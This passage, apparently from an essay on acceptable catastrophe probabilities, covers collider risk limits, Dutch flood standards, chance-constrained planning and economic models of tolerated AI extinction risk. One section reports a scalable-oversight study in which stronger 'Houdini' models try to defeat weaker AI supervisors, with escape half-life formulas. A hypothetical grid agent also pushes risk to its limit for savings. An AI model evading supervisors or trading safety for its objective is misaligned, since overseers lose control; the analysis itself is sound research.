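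The next derivation borrows from British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board, which then advised on radiation safety, wanted the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people to be below 1 in 100,000 per year, with further reductions until it was below one in a million. Kent assumes that a typical accident would kill about five people, and takes one in a million per year as the highest acceptable probability. Killing six billion people is 1.2 billion times worse in deaths alone, so

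$$10^{-6} \times \frac{5}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15} \text{ per year}$$

At that rate, the risk would add up to only about 1 in 70,000 over a period as long as the age of the universe.

This derivation is weaker than the first because the British figures limit the risk to each exposed individual. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone exposes each individual to that same risk, so it meets the rule as written. Kent's answer is a billion times lower because Kent treats the rule as a cap on total expected deaths, about 5 millionths of a death per year. A society that cares about the number of deaths may well want such a cap, but the Board's rule does not show that British policy already contained one. Using the Board's upper limit of 1 in 100,000 instead of one in a million would raise the result only to about 10⁻¹⁴.

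For the last limit, Kent adds the people who would never be born. Suppose that about ten billion people are alive at any time, that each lives for 100 years, and that humanity could last for the billion years in which the Earth remains habitable. The number of future lives is then

$$\frac{10^{10} \times 10^{9}}{10^{2}} = 10^{17}$$

This is ten million times the population at any one time, so the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year. The calculation leaves out migration to other planets, which could make the number much larger. It also assumes a reasonable chance that humanity would otherwise last that long. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is a hundred times smaller and the limit rises to 10⁻²⁰.

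The more serious disagreement is about whether a life that never begins is a loss. Kent thinks it is, and notes that the Board's guidelines give future people at least as much protection as people alive now. But those guidelines protect people who will exist from leaking waste, so they don't address whether preventing people from existing harms them. Kent accepts that it is hard to say who suffers this loss, and suggests asking whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone died and the planet stayed habitable. People who answer no will not accept 10⁻²² as the tolerated risk.

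### Risk aversion about large disasters

The limits so far have been inversely proportional to the number of deaths. Kent argues that this is the most lenient reasonable rule, because rational people are usually risk-averse. They buy insurance that costs more than its expected payout, and investors demand higher returns for riskier investments. With risk aversion, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people would be worse than 120 certain deaths, although Kent does not specify how much worse.

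In 1980, American nuclear advisers proposed a weighting that raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. The table applies this weighting to all three derivations to give some idea of the effect.

| Derivation | Kent's limit | With deaths raised to the power of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in total | about 2 × 10⁻¹² in total |
| British waste rule, people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | about 10⁻¹⁷ per year |
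| British waste rule, with future lives | 10⁻²² per year | about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ per year |

A mild-looking exponent thus lowers the limits by factors of roughly a hundred to several thousand. But the case for using one is less clear than Kent suggests. People insure their houses partly because losing a thousand dollars hurts more when they are already poor, but it is hard to see why the thousandth death should matter more than the first. A better reason to give extinction extra weight is that it destroys things a count of deaths leaves out, such as all human culture and any chance of recovery. This supports a larger estimate of the loss without requiring a general aversion to gambles with lives.

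### Objections to Kent's limits

One objection is that the derivations include the harm a risk could cause but not the benefits of taking it. Kent replies that the first derivation already accounts for benefits, because people who judge that RHIC should not go ahead if it were certain to kill 120 people know what physicists hoped to learn from it. This seems right for RHIC but not for every project, since people accept certain deaths for large enough benefits, as with road transport. Kent concedes that weighing benefits might show 10⁻¹⁵ to be too strict, but insists that the honest claim would then be that the benefits justify the risk, not that the risk is negligible, as Brookhaven had claimed. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²² as a ceiling for all activities. The benefits of advanced AI, for example, may be far larger than those of a collider.

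Another worry is that such strict standards would bring ordinary life to a halt. Kent replies that nobody has given specific examples, and that regulators already use limits of one in a million quite widely. More theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the RHIC bounds a great deal. If no adequate bound is available, Kent would delay or abandon the experiment.

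This only partly answers the objection. Most ordinary activities probably do have less than a 10⁻¹⁵ chance per year of ending humanity, so the limit itself would not rule them out. But requiring proof that they meet it might, because the chance of an error in the safety argument will usually be much larger than 10⁻¹⁵. Regulators could require proof only when someone has described a plausible way for an activity to kill everyone, which is close to what Kent has in mind, but they would then have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough.

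Some people also object that human survival is not the only thing of value, and that individuals willingly shorten their lives for pleasure. Kent grants this but sees no agreement on any other basis for public policy. Consent also matters, since the rest of humanity did not choose the collider's risk the way a mountaineer chooses the danger of climbing.

People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", which permits a new artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide strikes the Earth about once in 100 million years. Because some people might survive, the extinction risk is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per year. The supernova bound on RHIC, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, falls inside this range, so whether it passes the test depends on how many people one expects an asteroid to kill.

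Kent rightly rejects the test because an unavoidable risk does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. Almost everyone alive today will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how few deaths it added. The test also lets risks accumulate. If a thousand projects each passed at 10⁻⁹ per year, their combined risk would be one in a million per year, at least a hundred times the asteroid risk. At most, we can use the comparison to judge whether a single project would change humanity's total risk by much. That helps when deciding where to spend money on safety, but it does not make the project acceptable.

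### Samples from Mars

Space agencies have an explicit limit on the probability of a harm that could in principle spread across the Earth. Scientists think it very unlikely that Martian rock contains life, but if an organism from Mars established itself here, people might never be able to remove it. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended that a sample-return mission keep the probability of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle larger than 0.01 micrometres below one in a million. Mission planners already used that probability, but the panel lowered the size threshold from 0.2 micrometres because some biological particles are smaller than that.

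One in a million is a billion times higher than Kent's 10⁻¹⁵, but it limits the chance that a particle escapes, not the chance of extinction. Nearly all the protection depends on the belief that an escaped particle would do no harm. To keep expected deaths below one in a population of eight billion, the chance that a released particle kills everyone must be below 1 in 8,000. To reach 10⁻¹⁵ for a single mission, it must be below one in a billion. A limit on release is more practical than a limit on extinction because engineers can test seals and containers against it. However, nobody can test the chance that a released particle kills everyone, and the official figure does not specify it.

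### The Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three students proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability of losing control of an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate this probability before they build such a system. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%, and hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

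The accompanying model, by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, is about weaker AI systems that supervise stronger ones. It treats supervision as a game between a Guard and a stronger "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. Each has an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

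where E_G and E_H are the scores of the Guard and Houdini. If Houdini's score is 400 points higher, the Guard wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games. In one, a model tried to hide a flaw in code. In another, a judge had to find the truth in a debate between two models. They measured how a model's score in each game rises with its general ability, which they took from a public ranking based on users' preferences. Finally, they calculated the best chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks one stronger still.

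When the final system was 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, the chain succeeded in 9.4% of cases in a war game and 51.7% in the debate game. The debate result was the best, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. Tegmark's 90% is close to the war game's 90.6% failure rate, though the paper's main text does not offer 90% as an estimate of the Compton constant.

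The 90.6% figure is not the probability of a catastrophe. The experimenters told Houdini to defeat its supervisor, so the result doesn't account for the chance that a real system would not try. They tested single links and extrapolated to whole chains, and a company could add other safeguards. The result also depends heavily on the choice of a 400-point gap, and a smaller gap generally gives a better result. Engels and colleagues present the work as a first step and want others to repeat it in more realistic settings before using the result to estimate the risk of losing control.

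The paper also extends the constant to repeated attempts. If a supervised system has a chance p of escaping in every interval of length τ, and any escape is permanent, the time until the chance of keeping control falls to one half is

$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This half-life is less than a third of an interval when p is 90%, about 69 intervals when p is 1%, and about 231,000 intervals when p is three in a million. Lengthening τ, for instance by building such systems less often, increases the half-life without making any individual system safer.

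Other estimates are no more reliable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe, including 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton also said that anyone giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Later sources even misreport Compton's number. Engels and colleagues give it as 3 in 100,000, which is ten times too high, and The Guardian gives it as one in three million, which is about nine times too low.

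A better model would improve the estimate of p but would not provide ε. Tegmark asks companies to calculate a percentage but does not propose one at which they should stop. If Buck's account is right, Compton at least chose a limit and compared the risk with it. Kent wanted society to agree on limits well before any risky experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the outcome. A company that calculates its Compton constant before deciding what risk is acceptable will be tempted to accept whatever it finds.

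If the chance of losing control is 90%, the missing limit hardly matters, because every limit that scientists have proposed is far lower. The highest in AI Impacts' comparison is 2%, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said might be acceptable in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. If better evidence put the chance at 1 in 100,000, it would fall below Aaronson's limit but still exceed Compton's.

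## What price a tolerated probability puts on the harm

A regulator who refuses to put a money value on a catastrophe still implies one by choosing ε. Suppose that raising ε for the grid agent from one to two in a million per year would save $1 million a year. A regulator who refuses to raise it gives up $1 million to avoid an extra one-in-a-million chance of the months-long blackout, which implies a value for the blackout of at least $1 million / 10⁻⁶, or $1 trillion. If the regulator also declines to halve ε because that would cost $3 million a year, the implied value is at most $3 million / (0.5 × 10⁻⁶), or $6 trillion. This assumes that the regulator knows what the limit costs and cares about that cost.

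### The slope of the trade-off

Let J*(ε) be the best expected performance that any policy can reach under the limit ε. The implied price of a violation is the slope of this curve:

$$\lambda = \frac{dJ^*}{d\varepsilon}$$

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If each extra unit of risk adds less performance than the last, an agent that is penalized λ per violation but faces no limit will choose the same level of risk as an agent whose violation probability is capped at ε. So in principle, every limit that restrains the agent has a matching penalty.

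The multiplier can mislead, however, because it can be zero even when the requirement has transformed the plan. Andrieu and colleagues describe an investor who must be able to repay a loan with at least a stated probability. Once that probability passes about 65%, the best plan holds none of the risky asset, and repayment is certain. Tightening the requirement from 70% to 80% then changes nothing, so the multiplier is zero. Comparing two whole plans, as in the $1 million refusal, avoids this problem.

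### Van Dantzig's dikes

In February 1953 a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in the south-west of the Netherlands. A government committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the new dikes should be. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), he looked for the height that minimises the cost of the dikes plus the expected cost of future floods.

Raising a dike by X metres costs a fixed sum I₀ plus k per metre. Dutch tide records suggested that the yearly probability of water above a given height falls exponentially as the height increases, at a rate a per metre. If the water tops the dike, everything behind it is lost, at a value of V. With a discount rate of r, the total cost is

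$$C(X) = I_0 + kX + \frac{p_0 e^{-aX}\, V}{r}$$

where p₀ is the probability of a flood at the present height. Another metre costs k and reduces the expected losses at a rate of apV/r. The best height is where these are equal, which gives a probability of

$$p^* = \frac{kr}{aV}$$

If the loss V doubles, the best probability halves. The expected loss per year, p*V, is therefore kr/a behind every dike with the same building costs, however much the dike protects. This inverse proportion follows from the costs, because each tenfold cut in risk takes the same number of extra metres, whereas American dam regulators adopted a similar proportion as a rule. Where each further cut costs more than the last, the best probability falls more slowly than the loss grows.

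For central Holland, van Dantzig's most pessimistic inputs were a = 2.6, k = 42 million guilders, V = 20 billion guilders and r = 2% (4% interest less 2% economic growth). The formula gives about 1 in 62,000 per year. Van Dantzig's fuller model also allowed for dikes that slowly sink, and put the best height at 6.73 metres above sea level. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, converts this height to 1 in 166,000. With less extreme inputs, van Dantzig arrived at 6 metres, or about 1 in 25,000. The 73-centimetre difference in height therefore changes the probability by a factor of nearly seven.

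The 20 billion guilders was the value of the property, doubled to allow for deaths and other losses without a market price. For the 1953 flood, doubling implies a value of roughly a million guilders per death (the paper gives 100,000, which doesn't match its own figures). Yet doubling raises the dike by only about 27 centimetres, and any value per life that van Dantzig thought acceptable as a general norm would have raised it by a barely perceptible amount. Van Dantzig concluded that the authorities should choose the multiplying factor, and warned that part of their decision was already hidden in the choice of the other poorly known constants.

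One of those constants is the discount rate, r, and the best probability is proportional to it. Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at an arbitrary moment. In an example by Eijgenraam, raising the rate from 4% to 7% increases the best probability from 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 2,000.

The model assumes that people repair the dikes within a year. For a harm that can happen only once, the expected loss becomes pV/(r + p) instead of pV/r, which makes almost no difference while p is far below r. Irreversibility matters much more through its effect on V. Van Dantzig expected the loss to jump once a flood was so large that the country lacked the resources to reclaim the land, but he could not say where that point lay.

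### From the calculation to the law

The Delta Committee (1962) started from a water level rather than a probability. It reasoned that the 1953 storm could have been worse, and chose a level of 5 metres at the Hook of Holland, 1.15 metres above the 1953 flood. It then estimated the chance of a higher level at about 1 in 10,000 per year, although the records covered only a century. For areas with less at stake, it accepted a chance of about 1 in 4,000. The Committee used the economic calculations as a check, partly because it thought that money could not really express human sorrow and loss of life.

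According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016), the Committee calculated an appropriate flood probability of 1 in 125,000 for the most important area. This became a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the water level. The two figures are consistent if only one in 12.5 such water levels would breach a dike. Eijgenraam calls this factor a guess and points out that the flood defences in New Orleans collapsed long before water could flow over them. Van Dantzig was greatly disappointed by the legal standard.

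The price the standard implies depends on this guess. Solving the formula for the loss gives V = kr/(ap). With van Dantzig's pessimistic inputs, a flood probability of 1 in 10,000 implies a loss of about 3.2 billion guilders, less than a third of the value of the property alone. A probability of 1 in 125,000 implies a loss of about 40 billion.

Eijgenraam also found an error in van Dantzig's solution, which restored the same flood probability each time the dikes were renewed. The tolerated probability should fall as an area gets richer, because V rises. Raising a dike also has large fixed costs, so it is best to do it rarely and in big steps. With van Dantzig's pessimistic data, the dikes needed raising in 1953 if the flood probability was above 1 in 4,150. The actual probability was 1 in 263, and the work should have brought it down to 1 in 120,000.

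| Basis | Event | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Van Dantzig, less extreme inputs | Water tops the dike | 1 in 25,000 |
| Van Dantzig, pessimistic inputs | Water tops the dike | 1 in 166,000 |
| Delta Committee's calculation | Flood | 1 in 125,000 |
| Legal standard from 1958 | Water exceeds the design level | 1 in 10,000 |
| Legal maximum since 2017 | Flood through one segment of the dikes | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000 |

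The last three rows concern the same part of Holland. The current figures limit the probability of actual flooding, whatever makes the dike fail. Although some of them look looser than the old legal standard, the Expertise Network for Flood Protection considers the current figures stricter in practice for almost every segment.

The cost-benefit analysis behind the Dutch flood protection standards prices each death at €6.7 million. In a survey reported in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, people's answers implied a value of about €6 million for a life lost in a flood, compared with €2.5 million for one lost on the road. Even with a stated price, the best standard is uncertain, and its 80% confidence interval for an average area spans a factor of five.

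An explicit price did help the government decide where to spend money. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended standards ten times stricter everywhere, at a cost of €11.5 billion. The cost-benefit team found that only three regions needed stricter standards, at a cost of €3.7 billion. Investments elsewhere would have returned about 1% in their first year, below the required 5.5%.

### Using the whole allowance

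A dike builder who follows van Dantzig keeps reducing the risk as long as the reduction is worth its cost. An agent under a plain chance constraint instead lets a risk below ε rise whenever that improves its objective. In a small test problem by Andrieu and colleagues, the limit on the probability of failure is 30%, and the best decision fails with a probability of exactly 30%.

Suppose the grid agent's risk of a blackout is 2 in a million per year, and ε is 1 in 10,000. The agent could save $50,000 a year by postponing the replacement of old transformers, which would add 98 in a million to the risk and bring it up to ε. It will do so because its objective includes the saving but not the added risk. The owners would then be accepting the added risk for $50,000 / 0.000098, or about $510 million per expected blackout. If a blackout kills 50,000 people, that is about $10,000 per death. This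 trade would violate ALARP, but it satisfies the chance constraint.

Beyond ε, the constraint treats the harm as infinitely bad. Suppose the agent is exactly at its limit and finds a way to prevent 20 deaths a year from short outages, but the change would add a one-in-a-million chance of the blackout, or 0.05 expected deaths a year. The constraint still rules out the change, and even someone strongly averse to large disasters might struggle to justify that.

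### When free information does damage

Information cannot lower the expected utility of someone who maximises it, because they can always ignore the information. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives this as the usual reading of a theorem by David Blackwell, and shows that it can fail when several players respond to one another. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found that it can also fail for a single decision maker under a chance constraint. In Blau's example, free information has a negative value, and perfect information has a lower value than a sample.

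Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance that the grid's transformers share a hidden defect. The cheap way of running the grid carries a blackout risk of 2 in 10,000 per year if the defect is present and no risk otherwise. The expensive way carries no risk and costs $10 million more. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the cheap way is just acceptable, because its overall annual risk is 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001.

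Now suppose someone offers the operator a free test that finds 60% of defects and never raises a false alarm. The alarm sounds in 30% of cases. When it does, the risk of the cheap way is 2 in 10,000, so the operator has to switch to the expensive way. The average cost of switching is 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million. With a perfect test, the alarm sounds in 50% of cases and the average cost is $5 million.

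| | No test | Partial test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average extra operating cost | 0 | $3 million | $5 million |
| Probability of a blackout | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 0 |
| Total expected cost if a blackout costs $20 billion | $2 million | $3.8 million | $5 million |
| Total expected cost if a blackout costs $200 billion | $20 million | $11 million | $5 million |

The agent's objective counts only the operating cost in the first row, and by that measure more information is worse. The perfect test removes a 1-in-10,000 risk of a blackout but raises operating cost by $5 million, so it leaves the operator better off overall only if a blackout costs more than $50 billion. Whatever a blackout costs, an operator judged on operating cost has a reason to refuse a free test for defects.

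Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in the 1950s, disputed Blau's criticism of it. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) wrote that Blau "believes" the dilemma follows, and complained that he had only sketched his wider objections. Andrew Hogan, James Morris and Howard Thompson renewed the criticism in 1981. Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* that the analysis of their example was "itself in error". In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) answered that Charnes and Cooper had missed the main issue and left the 1981 conclusions intact.

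Raj Jagannathan attempted another defence by turning the constrained problem into one of maximising utility, where the value of information is never negative. LaValle (1987) objected that the two problems are not equivalent, so this result does not refute Blau.

In the grid example, the paradox disappears if the limit applies once, to the whole plan, before anyone runs the test. The operator may then ignore the alarm, because the risk averaged over both cases is still 1 in 10,000. But after an alarm, the operator would knowingly be running a defective grid at a risk of twice ε. A regulator would probably insist on applying the limit to the risk given the current evidence, and would then have to make the test compulsory.

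### Reasons to set a limit anyway

The three objections all arise because a chance constraint leaves the harm out of the objective. The obvious alternative is to put a price on the harm in the objective and penalize the agent for risking it. Andrieu and colleagues prefer constraints when one aim, such as staying alive, is hard to express in the same unit as the others. People who would never agree on the price of 50,000 deaths may still agree on a tolerated probability ε, perhaps for different reasons.

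A small error in the penalty can also cause a large change in risk. Suppose one way of running the grid saves $10 million a year but carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of the blackout, while the only alternative carries none. At a penalty of $100 billion, the two options are equally good. At $95 billion the agent takes the whole risk, and at $105 billion it takes none. If 1,000 regions face the same choice, a penalty that is 5% too low exposes all of them to the risk. No one can price an irreversible harm to within 5%. Even Dutch valuations of a single death differ by more than a factor of two between floods and roads. By contrast, if ε is 5% too high, the tolerated risk is only 5% too high.

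This argument applies mainly when the agent has a few very different options. But dikes can be built a little higher or lower, so a 5% error in V changes the best probability by about 5%. A limit set at the wrong level can also cause large losses, although they are harder to see.

A limit and a penalty can work together. The agent then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - c\,P_{\pi}(\text{violation}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\pi}(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon$$

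Here c can be a price that almost everyone considers too low, because ε still caps the risk. With c at $20 billion, postponing the transformer replacement would save the agent $50,000 but add $1.96 million in penalties, so it replaces the transformers on time. The limit still blocks worthwhile gains that require a risk above ε, and a free test can still leave the operator in Blau's dilemma worse off.

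Dutch flood law already combines a limit on individual risk with cost-benefit analysis. No resident may face a risk of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000 per year. If a flood would kill 1% of the people in an area and nobody could leave in time, its annual probability can be at most 1 in 1,000. In a small, deep polder where it would kill 10%, the maximum is 1 in 10,000. The government uses either this maximum or the result of the cost-benefit analysis, whichever is stricter. The limit on individual risk determines the standard for about a third of the dike segments. For six segments, the government also took into account that a flood could kill unusually many people at once.

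### The value of waiting

The prices so far assume a choice between acting now and never acting, but people can often wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this choice for wilderness that developers could never restore. They found that if people can learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value, because they can still develop it later but cannot undo development. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, and the OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

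Suppose a region could hand its grid to an AI agent this year or next. The agent would bring benefits of $20 million in the first year and $200 million over all later years. There is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that would cause a months-long blackout before anyone could intervene, at a net loss of $20 billion. The expected value of deploying it now is

$$0.99 \times 220 - 0.01 \times 20{,}000 = 17.8 \text{ million dollars}$$

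An ordinary cost-benefit test therefore favours deployment. But if a year of research would reveal the flaw, the region could wait and deploy the agent only if it is sound, which is worth 0.99 × 200 = $198 million. Waiting forgoes the first year's benefits but is still eleven times better than deploying now. It remains the better choice as long as the research has more than about a 10% chance of finding the flaw when there is one.

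Being able to wait also lowers the risk that the region should tolerate. If the region must deploy now or never, deploying is worthwhile as long as the chance of a flaw is below about 1.1%. If it can wait for conclusive research, deploying now is worthwhile only when the chance is below 0.1%, because deploying early gains only the first year's $20 million.

Waiting has no such advantage if the only way to find the flaw is to run the agent on a real grid. A trial on one small network might then be better than full deployment or delay. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some standard conclusions change when development can be partial. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example if people die in short outages that the agent would have prevented.

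## How much catastrophe risk the benefits of advanced AI could justify

Advanced AI might kill everyone, but it might also cure most diseases or make people many times richer. A philosopher and several economists have calculated the highest probability of extinction that such benefits would justify. Their answers range from about one in a million to more than 90%, mainly because they disagree about how much the benefits are worth.

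### The break-even rule

Let V₀ be the value of the future without the technology, and V₁ its value with the technology if nothing goes wrong. Extinction counts as zero. Launching the technology yields V₁ with probability 1 − p, so it has a higher expected value than refusing when

$$(1-p)\,V_1 > V_0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < 1 - \frac{V_0}{V_1}$$

A technology that makes the future 10% better justifies a catastrophe risk of up to 9%, and one that makes it ten times better justifies up to 90%. Setting the tolerated probability ε at these break-even points allows enough risk to cancel the whole expected benefit, which would make the gamble worth no more than refusing it.

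The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the value of the future in years of life for people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. The average remaining life would then be about 1,400 years, and the highest justified risk would be

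$$1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone alive today will die within a century if nothing changes. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

The 97% limit depends on a very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as 40, and the limit falls to 44%.

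### Bostrom's timing models

The simple rule compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's fuller models allow a launch at any time t, while safety research gradually reduces the risk. Without discounting, the expected remaining life of someone alive today is

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second counts the years after it, multiplied by the chance of living until the launch and the chance of surviving it. With a discount rate of ρ, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

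$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \rho + r}$$

If the risk falls by 10% a year and there is no discounting, p* is 19%. Being able to wait therefore lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 19%, much as it did for the region that could delay handing over its grid. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discount rate | Risk at launch |
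|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3.4% | 4 years | 3.2% |

A long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast, and without discounting, waiting is also pointless when progress is very slow. Discounting lengthens the waits because it shrinks the benefit of living for centuries but barely changes the danger of an early death. In the first row, it changes an immediate launch to a 29-year delay.

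Bostrom also considers a future in which life is better as well as longer. Assuming that the risk falls by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the acceptable risk rises from 15% to 25% if life after the launch is twice as good. But it never exceeds 34%, however good that life becomes, because a year's delay adds only a small chance that people die before they can benefit, while safety research during that year reduces the chance of catastrophe at launch by more.

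Another version gives extra years less value as life gets longer. It uses health economics estimates in which doubling a person's remaining life makes it about 67% more valuable. This makes the best waiting times before launch longer but reduces the risk at launch only modestly. Under the simple rule, the same adjustment lowers the limit from 97% to 93%, because 1,400 years are still worth about 14 times as much as 40.

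The most detailed models separate the time before developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom does not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence. He assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once researchers can study the real system, stays fast for about a year and then slows down. Under this assumption, the best pause often lasts months or a few years, and it can be worth reaching AGI sooner to start the period of faster research. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends largely on the assumed speedup, for which the paper has no data.

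Bostrom then adds safety tests. The decision maker starts out considering seven levels of risk equally likely, from 1% to 99%, and tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes a test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so a few passes do little to show which risk a system has. Unless the initial risk is high, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two, though repeated failures lengthen the wait.

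### Economic growth as the benefit

Greater wealth justifies much less risk than longer life in most economic models, because extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Society chooses how many years to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

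$$\delta\, v(c) \le g$$

where δ is the yearly extinction risk, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. At first, another year of AI costs 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption and brings a gain of 10%. As people get richer, v rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

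How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however large consumption becomes.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
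| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year of AI costs 12% of consumption and adds only 10%. Society should then decline the technology immediately for all three values of γ. Jones says that both yearly risk figures are made up, yet when γ is 1, moving from 1% to 2% lowers the overall risk society should accept from 33% to zero.

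The ceiling on utility also limits the extinction risk that a one-off gamble could justify. With γ at 2 and v at 6, today's utility is six-sevenths of the maximum. By the break-even rule, even infinite consumption would then justify an extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. With γ at 3, the limit is about 8%.

Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Such gains are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, and their value does not fall as people become richer, so they can justify large risks even when γ is high. This explains much of the gap between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's 97%. Bostrom's main argument would be much weaker if superintelligence made people rich but did not lengthen their lives.

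### A planner who weighs extinction against faster growth

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner ask how much catastrophe risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should accept. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover, and by 5% to 40% a year if an AI that shares human goals runs the economy. If the AI has the wrong goals, everyone dies. Their risk-aversion parameter, θ (theta), plays the same role as Jones's γ. The table uses a 3% discount rate and 30% growth.

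| θ | Highest tolerated chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | after 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | after 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | after 196 years |
| 2 | 0.00115%, or 1 in 87,000 | after 379 years |

When θ is 0.7, the value of a good outcome is infinite, so any chance of reaching it outweighs a finite loss. This result is more a product of the formula than a guide to what anyone should do. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most empirical studies of individual choices support, and take 1.5 as realistic. Slower growth lowers the tolerated risk further. At 5% growth, the planner accepts a risk of 8.7% when θ is 1 and 0.11% when it is 1.5.

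In some cases the planner rejects the technology altogether. With θ at 2, a 3-in-100,000 chance of immediate extinction is enough for the planner to refuse, even if there is no risk afterward. With θ at 1.5 or above, the planner also refuses an AI whose yearly extinction risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, unless that effect is extremely small. If the risk rises but then levels off, the planner with θ at 1.5 accepts at most about 1 in 11,000 per year.

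These very low figures depend on an assumption about the minimum people need to survive. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so someone who consumes $47,000 a year could stay alive on one dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones's figure, based on what Americans pay for safety, is 6 times. If the minimum is raised until the model matches Jones's figure, the planner accepts an extinction risk of about 16% instead of 0.28%. Greater risk aversion still lowers the tolerated risk, but by far less than in the table.

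Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. They use θ = 1 because higher values lead the planner either to refuse the technology or to give up almost everything. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up these shares of consumption every year, for ever:

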